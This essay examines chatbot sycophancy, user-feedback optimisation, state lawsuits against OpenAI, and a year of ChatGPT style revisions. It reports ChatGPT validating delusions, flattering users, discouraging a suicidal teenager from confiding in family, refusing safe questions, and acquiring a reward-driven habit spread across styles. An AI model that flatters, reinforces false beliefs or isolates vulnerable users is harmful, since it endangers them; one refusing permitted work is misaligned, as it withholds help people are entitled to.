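Conlon and Schwardmann compare a sycophantic adviser with no adviser, while Cheng and colleagues compare it with a disapproving one. A sycophantic adviser can be better than none and still worse than a more candid one. The topic also matters. Someone deciding how to invest has little pride at stake and may welcome new facts, whereas someone describing a quarrel supplies all the facts, so a chatbot that accepts their version does nothing to correct it. In the *Science* study, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

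Naveed and Fain found smaller effects. People changed their opinions in roughly 37% of discussions, with little difference between the four versions of the model. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the model's feedback, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they had used. The emails were simple, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, so there may have been little for candid criticism to improve.

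None of these experiments lasted longer than one session, so they provide little evidence about people who talk to a flattering model for hours a day. Most of the serious harms that journalists and lawyers have described involved that kind of use.

### Reported harms and the lawsuits

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. An accountant in New York came to believe, with the chatbot's encouragement, that he was living in a simulation. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, talked to ChatGPT about suicide and died in April 2025. The chatbot had periodically suggested a crisis line but had also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

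HH can't be responsible for most of this, because it was the default for only a few days. The reporters link the crises to ChatGPT's behaviour throughout the spring and summer. Their cases show what happened to particular people, but not how often it happens or what would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Some of them would have been ill anyway. The estimate also dates from after GPT-5's release, and that model was less likely to validate delusions, so the estimate doesn't measure the effect of GPT-4o.

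On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Their central allegation is that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states allege that the company then abused this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. Arizona also alleges that the chatbot sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

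OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system could be perfect. It said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. That average could be low even if the allegation is true, because the states are concerned with a minority of users who may spend far longer.

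The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so what OpenAI told the public matters as well as what the model did. Florida, which in June became the first state to sue, quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement about GPT-4o's overly supportive answers, according to PPC Land. HH's history gives some support to the claim that OpenAI put usage ahead of its staff's doubts. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI planned to deceive, since the company withdrew HH, published an explanation and called the launch "the wrong call".

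### Sycophancy tests and launch reviews

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. These tests need to cover several kinds of pressure, because a model can resist one and give in to another. In Naveed and Fain's experiments, the unprompted model was far better at sticking to correct answers than the hard sycophantic version. But when a user said "I really like" a poem or an argument, the unprompted model's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons where there was a difference, compared with 90.4% for the hard version. A lab that tested only factual answers would have missed this. Even the objective version's feedback usually became more negative when users said they disliked the work.

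People can also recognise sycophancy when asked about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and gave clearly higher scores to the ones designed to be sycophantic. A short questionnaire like this during an A/B test might have revealed the problem with HH, because users would have reported how the model behaved instead of whether they liked it.

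OpenAI's larger reform was to let concerns about a model's behaviour block its launch. It promised to consider faults in personality, reliability and honesty in its safety review, and to stop a launch because of testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce small updates, including their known faults. Under these rules, the doubts about HH could have been enough to delay it. But a few experienced testers could also block a model that most people would be better off with. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI keeps its promise, because they never see the models it blocks.

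OpenAI also told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback wouldn't have too much influence. In the business plan example, this would mean keeping the weight on approval below a third. But since the tipping point is lower for personal questions, a lab might need a different weight for each kind of conversation.

Cheng and colleagues doubt that companies will solve the problem voluntarily, because users prefer the behaviour that harms them. They suggest that regulators require an audit before release. In a December 2025 letter, a group of state attorneys general asked 13 companies to test for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release and to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety", according to California Insider. OpenAI said it shared their concerns and was reviewing the letter.

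### The case for user signals

Labs would be wrong to ignore what users think. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, and users notice faults that no one thought to test for. Users identified the problem with HH within two days, after the company's own process had missed it. Lab staff can also misjudge users, as the protest over GPT-4o's removal showed that August. Without user signals, a lab would have to rely on its employees' taste and on benchmarks that leave out much of what people care about.

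OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". But the company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This distinction is sensible because someone who gets a quick answer and returns the next day with a new question probably finds the product useful, while a long session may mean only that the model prolonged the conversation.

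HH is the obvious test of this argument, and return visits failed it because people came back more often to a version that OpenAI soon judged to be worse for them. Return visits can therefore rise even when a version has a serious fault. The A/B test doesn't prove that flattery brought people back, because it compared whole versions, and HH also had a better memory and fresher data.

Heavy use isn't clearly a good sign either. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that the trial's randomly assigned conditions made no significant difference, while heavier voluntary use went with more loneliness and emotional dependence. Lonely people may use chatbots more, in which case ChatGPT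 might be doing them no harm, or even some good. But frequent use still wouldn't show that they were thriving.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results are partly reassuring. Their participants most wanted a chatbot's help with the decisions where it later proved useful to them, and people who used AI at least weekly were, if anything, less likely to have their leanings reinforced. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. Competition for users may therefore push models towards sycophancy only up to a point, at least for everyday decisions.

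User signals are safest when a lab uses them to find problems and judges the fixes some other way. Engineers can use a cluster of thumbs-down ratings to choose which conversations to read, without using the ratings as a reward. To find out whether an update helps people, a lab could give it to a random group of users and ask them weeks later how the advice turned out. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was working on better ways to measure lasting benefit rather than immediate reactions, but it didn't describe them.

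The pressure to use quicker measures remained. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

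## Are labs competing on character instead of scores?

OpenAI could raise daily use, as that memo asked, by making ChatGPT more capable or by making it more pleasant to talk to. The argument that labs will increasingly choose the second way has four premises:

1. Leading models already handle everyday requests so well that most users can't feel a higher score.
2. Users feel a change in style from the first answer.
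3. Developers can change style quickly and cheaply in post-training.
4. User signals show developers what to change.

Altman stated the first premise soon after GPT-5's launch, when, according to AiNews, he said that models "have already saturated the chat use case" and are "not going to get much better". The third premise comes from Lambert, who calls post-training the quickest place to add a feature and says changes that succeed there later move into earlier stages of training. He also sees preference training as a way to learn "in real time" what users want from a product. Simo supports the second and fourth premises, arguing that AI can feel much more personal than other technology and citing user research as a reason to let people choose a tone.

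Neither Simo nor Lambert fully argues that labs are competing on character instead of scores. Simo presented GPT-5.1 as both better at complex problems and more natural to talk to. Lambert writes that researchers don't yet know how much character training can improve users' opinion of a model.

### A year of changes to ChatGPT

ChatGPT's default model is the best case for testing the argument, because OpenAI changed the model's style repeatedly between November 2025 and October 2026 and explained each change.

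OpenAI had already merged the small Model Behavior team, which does this work, into the larger post-training group in August 2025, according to TechCrunch. The merger brought the team closer to the training itself. It may also have made the team, which had thought HH felt off, less independent. In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to put side projects on hold and improve ChatGPT. Schechner, Jin and Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal that his memo called for "better use of user signals". But scores had helped cause the alarm, because Google's Gemini 3 had just overtaken OpenAI's models on several public tests.

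OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* announcement (12 November 2025) described the new default as "warmer by default and more conversational". In one of its examples, a user has spilled coffee before a meeting and asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 replied that "most people probably didn't think that". GPT-5.1 Thinking replied "no, they didn't" and ended with "Take a breath. You're good." GPT-5.1's answer is warmer, but also more certain about something the model couldn't know.

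Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1, Along With Renamed and New Personalities* (2025), a technology blog post, dismissed this kind of warmer personality as "emotional junk food" and accused OpenAI of giving some users what they wanted instead of what was good for them.

By the following March, OpenAI was removing some of what it had promoted. In *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026), it acknowledged complaints that GPT-5.2 Instant was preachy, refused safe questions and could sound "cringe". It said it was cutting back on phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." It described tone, relevance and conversational flow as "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks".

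OpenAI illustrated the change with a user who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant began with "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." GPT-5.3 Instant began with "A lot of people struggle with dating in San Francisco". OpenAI praised the new answer for leaving out the unnecessary reassurance, but the new answer still reassures the user. Its opening sentence goes on to say that there usually isn't anything wrong with such people, and a later heading is "You might not be the problem". The new answer is also longer, with nine numbered reasons instead of six. The change was therefore smaller than OpenAI's description suggests, although the new opening sounds less like a counsellor.

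In another example, a user asked for help with trajectories in long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant refused to make any calculation for hitting a real target, while GPT-5.3 Instant asked about the bow and arrow and started on the physics. Like the previous change, this one may make the assistant less irritating to users, but it also altered what the model was willing to do.

OpenAI had to correct GPT-5.3 Instant too. In the launch announcement, the model ends an answer about baseball by offering to explain why the off-season felt quiet, "which is actually an interesting signal". OpenAI updated the model later that month to reduce teasers of this kind.

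In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) promised answers that were "tighter and more to-the-point without losing substance". In one example, a user asked how to tell a coworker to "quit yapping", and the new model used 30.2% fewer words than its predecessor. OpenAI conceded that the older answer was more complete, particularly on what not to say, but thought it too elaborate for a casual question. That preference is reasonable, but the shorter answer did lose some substance.

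About four weeks later, OpenAI replaced this version because it was "too bullet pilled", in the words of a research lead quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. The next version used fewer bullet points and gave fewer overlong answers. In late June, OpenAI released a third version, which it called "much more fun to talk to", Hall reported in *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT's most-used model works again, details here*.

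A version of GPT-5.6 Sol took over for paying users in August. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) compares its answer with GPT-5.5 Instant's when a user asks whether they can cycle to Ocean Beach after work without getting soaked. Both models said yes and warned of a headwind. The older one also mentioned an official warning about high surf and rip currents, in case the user planned to stay on the beach. The newer one left this out, and OpenAI praised it for keeping "only the details the rider needs". Most riders would probably agree, since the user hadn't asked about the surf, but anyone who went for a swim would have needed the warning.

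### Scores in the same announcements

The sequence shows that OpenAI treats style as something to design and revise. It doesn't show that style replaced ability as a target, because OpenAI advertised other improvements each time:

| Default model | Change in style | Other improvement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant (November 2025) | Warmer and more playful | Gains in mathematics and coding |
| GPT-5.3 Instant (March 2026) | Fewer refusals, lectures and dramatic phrases | 26.8% fewer hallucinations on high-stakes topics, with web search |
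| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | Shorter, with less formatting and fewer emoji | 52.5% fewer false claims on high-stakes topics |
| First revision | Fewer bullet points | Better factual accuracy and multilingual performance |
| Second revision (June 2026) | More fun to talk to | More reliable with complex constraints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Chat (August 2026) | More focused | 68% fewer responses with a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant |

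OpenAI mentioned "significant improvements" on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Codeforces, a site for programming contests, even in its GPT-5.1 announcement, which was mostly about conversation, but didn't give the scores in the text. OpenAI published scores for GPT-5.5 Instant. According to Quartz (2026), the model scored 81.2 on AIME 2025, up from GPT-5.3 Instant's 65.4, and 76 on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images and text, up from 69.2.

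Scores are even more prominent when a lab launches its strongest model. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* quotes OpenAI's announcement of "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", which scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 with tables comparing the model's benchmark scores to those of its rivals.

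### Can users feel the difference?

Few people ask ChatGPT competition math questions, so most would not have noticed a 16-point gain on AIME. But factual errors also fell sharply in OpenAI's internal tests of medical, legal and financial questions, which ordinary users do ask. That contradicts Altman's view that chat models had little left to improve.

The first premise may still hold for a different reason. Users rarely see the errors a model avoids. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together and gets a correct answer can't tell that last month's model would have got it wrong. Accuracy can improve a great deal without users noticing, so a lab that relied only on what users notice would put too little work into it.

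Users do notice mistakes they can check. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone uploads their algebra and asks if it looks right. GPT-5.3 Instant wrongly concludes that the equation has no real solution, while GPT-5.5 Instant finds the user's error and solves the equation. A student who handed in the first model's answer would soon learn that it was wrong. But both models begin by calling the incorrect work correct and only identify the problem further down, so a student who stopped at the first line would get the wrong answer from either.

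The evidence for the second premise is stronger. In Tom's Guide's *I tested GPT-5.5 Instant*, the reviewer found the model "noticeably different" straight away because requests for quick feedback no longer produced an essay. The reviewer already knew that OpenAI had promised shorter answers, though, and this may have shaped that impression. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) warns that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone can cause a backlash, as the protest over GPT-4o showed. In Arena's blind votes, however, tone made little difference once the operators had accounted for length.

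The argument also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that users choose or keep an assistant because of its style. People can notice a new tone, complain about it and keep using the assistant. Of the main attractions people named in Awan and colleagues' survey, only Grok's looser content policy had much to do with character. ChatGPT grew from more than 800 million weekly users to 1 billion between November 2025 and August 2026, but OpenAI changed the model's abilities, memory and price plans over the same period, so outsiders can't tell how much of that growth came from style.

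### Quick changes with slow side effects

Post-training is quick. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant in about seven weeks, each with a different style. But OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the effects of a change can take much longer to find and undo.

After GPT-5.1's launch, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%, as the models began putting these creatures in their metaphors. The numbers didn't alarm OpenAI at first, but the habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time engineers traced it to "Nerdy", one of the style options that users can choose. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in all the others.

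OpenAI had trained the models with a reward signal that encouraged the Nerdy style. Engineers compared answers to the same problem and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets they checked, this signal tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI gave the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But all the styles share one set of weights, and mentions of goblins also increased without the prompt, at nearly the same relative rate. Some of the model's answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which could teach the habit to later models.

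OpenAI retired the Nerdy style in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 had already started training. It also tended to mention goblins, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the mentions.

A stray mention of goblins does little harm and is easy to count. The same process could spread a habit that is harder to see, such as overconfidence, from a style that few people use to everyone's answers. Post-training makes it easy to try a change in character, but a lab still has to test what else the change affected.

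The third premise also raises a problem for the conclusion. If one lab can make its model's answers warmer or shorter in a few weeks, so can its competitors. A popular style may win users only until the others copy it.

### What complaints can't settle

OpenAI could tell from user signals that something was wrong with each version, but not how far to change it. Users found GPT-5 cold, so OpenAI made GPT-5.1 warmer. Users then found GPT-5.2 overbearing, so OpenAI toned down its successor. It shortened the answers in May and made the model more fun in June. A higher score on a mathematics test is always better, but people don't agree on whether a model should be more or less warm.

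The two sets of complaints may have come from different people. Someone who liked GPT-5's manner had no reason to write about it in August 2025, but had a reason once it changed. If so, each revision pleases the people who complained most recently and prompts others to complain, while the average satisfaction score could stay the same.

Simo acknowledges that people may ask for things that don't serve them. In Simo's example, someone who could edit a husband's personality would be tempted to make him always agree, which is obviously a bad idea. One of OpenAI's June changes could create a similar problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Instant now better understands what users actually want* describes a model that, when users push back or clarify, "should adapt more effectively instead of repeating its original approach". Users want that after a misunderstanding, but when they are simply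 mistaken, repeating the original answer may be right. In August, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol would offer a correction "when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful", so the company was evidently aware of the risk.

### Are the models' characters alike?

Several other labs have worked on style. Anthropic has trained Claude's character since 2024, Meta tuned a version of Maverick to please Arena's voters, and Moonshot AI rewarded Kimi K2 for conversational quality. These cases don't show that the labs now care less about scores, and Anthropic originally presented its character training as safety work. If labs were competing on character, their models might become more distinct, but *Same Voice, Different Lab* suggests that the models are already much alike.

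Krishna and colleagues tested nine models in early 2026, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. As in their comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, they ranked 144 traits by how often each model favoured them.

They then compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two models put the traits in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average across the 36 pairs of models was 0.76. Correlations ranged from 0.64, between Alibaba's Qwen 3 and a small model called Trinity, to 0.91, between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

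All nine models favoured traits that suit an office assistant, such as "systematic" and "precise", over creative ones, such as "poetic" and "playful". "Foolish" and "sycophantic" were among the 15 least favoured traits for every model. The models from xAI, Alibaba and Mistral favoured creative traits the most. GPT-5.1 favoured them the least, although OpenAI had just advertised the model's playfulness.

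The models' rankings differed much more for traits in the middle. Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of a trait's rank across the nine models. It averaged 9.2 places for the most favoured traits, 22.5 for those ranked 51st to 100th and 15.7 for the least favoured. For "poetic" it was 36.8, close to the figure of about 41.6 (√((144² − 1)/12)) expected if each model had ranked the 144 traits at random.

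Averaging partly explains this pattern, because a trait can average close to first place only if nearly every model ranks it highly, while a trait that the models rank very differently will average somewhere in the middle. The high correlations are also less surprising than they look, because the list includes traits that no developer would want. Two assistants with quite different manners could still both rank "precise" above "foolish".

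The study has other limits. Krishna and colleagues often tested a company's smaller model to save money, used single replies instead of conversations, and relied on one model, GLM 4.5 Air, as the judge. They also tested the nine models only once, so their results show that the models were similar in early 2026, but not that they had been becoming more similar. The only comparison over time is between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1.

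That comparison suggests that two models can share most of their character and still differ in the part users care about. The correlation between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 was 0.83, higher than the average for a pair of the nine models, though GPT-5.1 was closer still to Claude Haiku 4.5. Yet users had protested, some of them in grief, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a near relative of GPT-5.1. Some objected to losing the choice, but many missed GPT-4o's manner.

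Krishna and colleagues attribute the similarity to factors such as the labs' similar training text, overlapping groups of human raters and similar safety rules. Competition could also make models similar. If every lab finds that most of its users want a calm, organised assistant, each has to provide one to keep up, and none stands out by doing so. The remaining differences may lie more in values than in manner. When Zhang and colleagues forced models to choose between conflicting principles, models from different companies often made different choices.

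### Settings and memory

A lab could also let users choose a style instead of picking one for everyone. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI offered eight styles: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. Four of these were older options with new names. For example, Friendly had been called Listener and Efficient Robot. OpenAI also began testing separate controls for how concise, warm and easy to scan the answers are.

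If most people used these settings, the default would matter much less. The only available figure suggests they may not, since the Nerdy style produced one response in 40. Other styles may have been more popular, and OpenAI probably wouldn't have retired Nerdy if many users had depended on it. The goblins also showed that training for one style changed the others, so the styles aren't independent products.

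Another reason the default will stay important is that, according to Simo's account of OpenAI's research, most people want a single assistant that adapts its tone to the conversation, and many prefer simple choices to a long list of settings. A preset chosen for quick searches may be wrong when the same user wants to talk about a bereavement. The default model has to judge the difference itself, and how well it does so depends on its training.

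Personalisation may give a lab a more lasting advantage than tone. Simo reports that people's sense of ChatGPT's personality depends closely on what it remembers about them. In one of OpenAI's May examples, a user asks for a new place to drink tea. GPT-5.3 Instant lists shops in San Francisco, while GPT-5.5 Instant bases its answer on the tea house the user already visits and their dislike of sugary drinks. A competitor could copy the friendly tone in weeks, but it doesn't have the user's past chats. People might stay with an assistant that has their history even if they preferred another's manner.

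### Chat and agents

OpenAI now develops its conversational models separately from its models for longer tasks. Its August update to GPT-5.6 Sol was "optimized for everyday chats" and changed the model only in the Chat part of ChatGPT, not in Codex or in Work, its agent for office tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe the same split in the next generation. GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrived in Work and Codex on 22 September, and a separate GPT-6 release for Chat followed on 7 October.

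OpenAI also sells the two kinds of product differently. It promoted GPT-6 in Chat mainly through the form of its answers, which can now include diagrams, side-by-side comparisons and working tools such as a bill-splitting calculator. Wheatley (2026) described the launch the same way in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*. For GPT-6.1 Sol, which runs in Work and Codex, OpenAI instead advertised "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's standard price for developers. The four premises fit Chat much better than Work and Codex. A coding agent's program either works or doesn't, and its user may never read most of the text the agent generates.

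Ability also matters within Chat, because OpenAI charges for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* points out that free users lost access to OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models. OpenAI replied that free users' new default, GPT-5.6 Luna, was still better than the model it replaced. Both statements are true, but OpenAI would have trouble persuading users to pay for more ability if they couldn't feel the difference.

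Agents still have a style, and some are starting to talk more. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and keep working between conversations. Since late October, some American subscribers have been able to exchange text messages with their dot, which can also text first when it has news. OpenAI therefore has to decide how often an agent should interrupt people, and a wrong choice would annoy them even if the agent did its work well.
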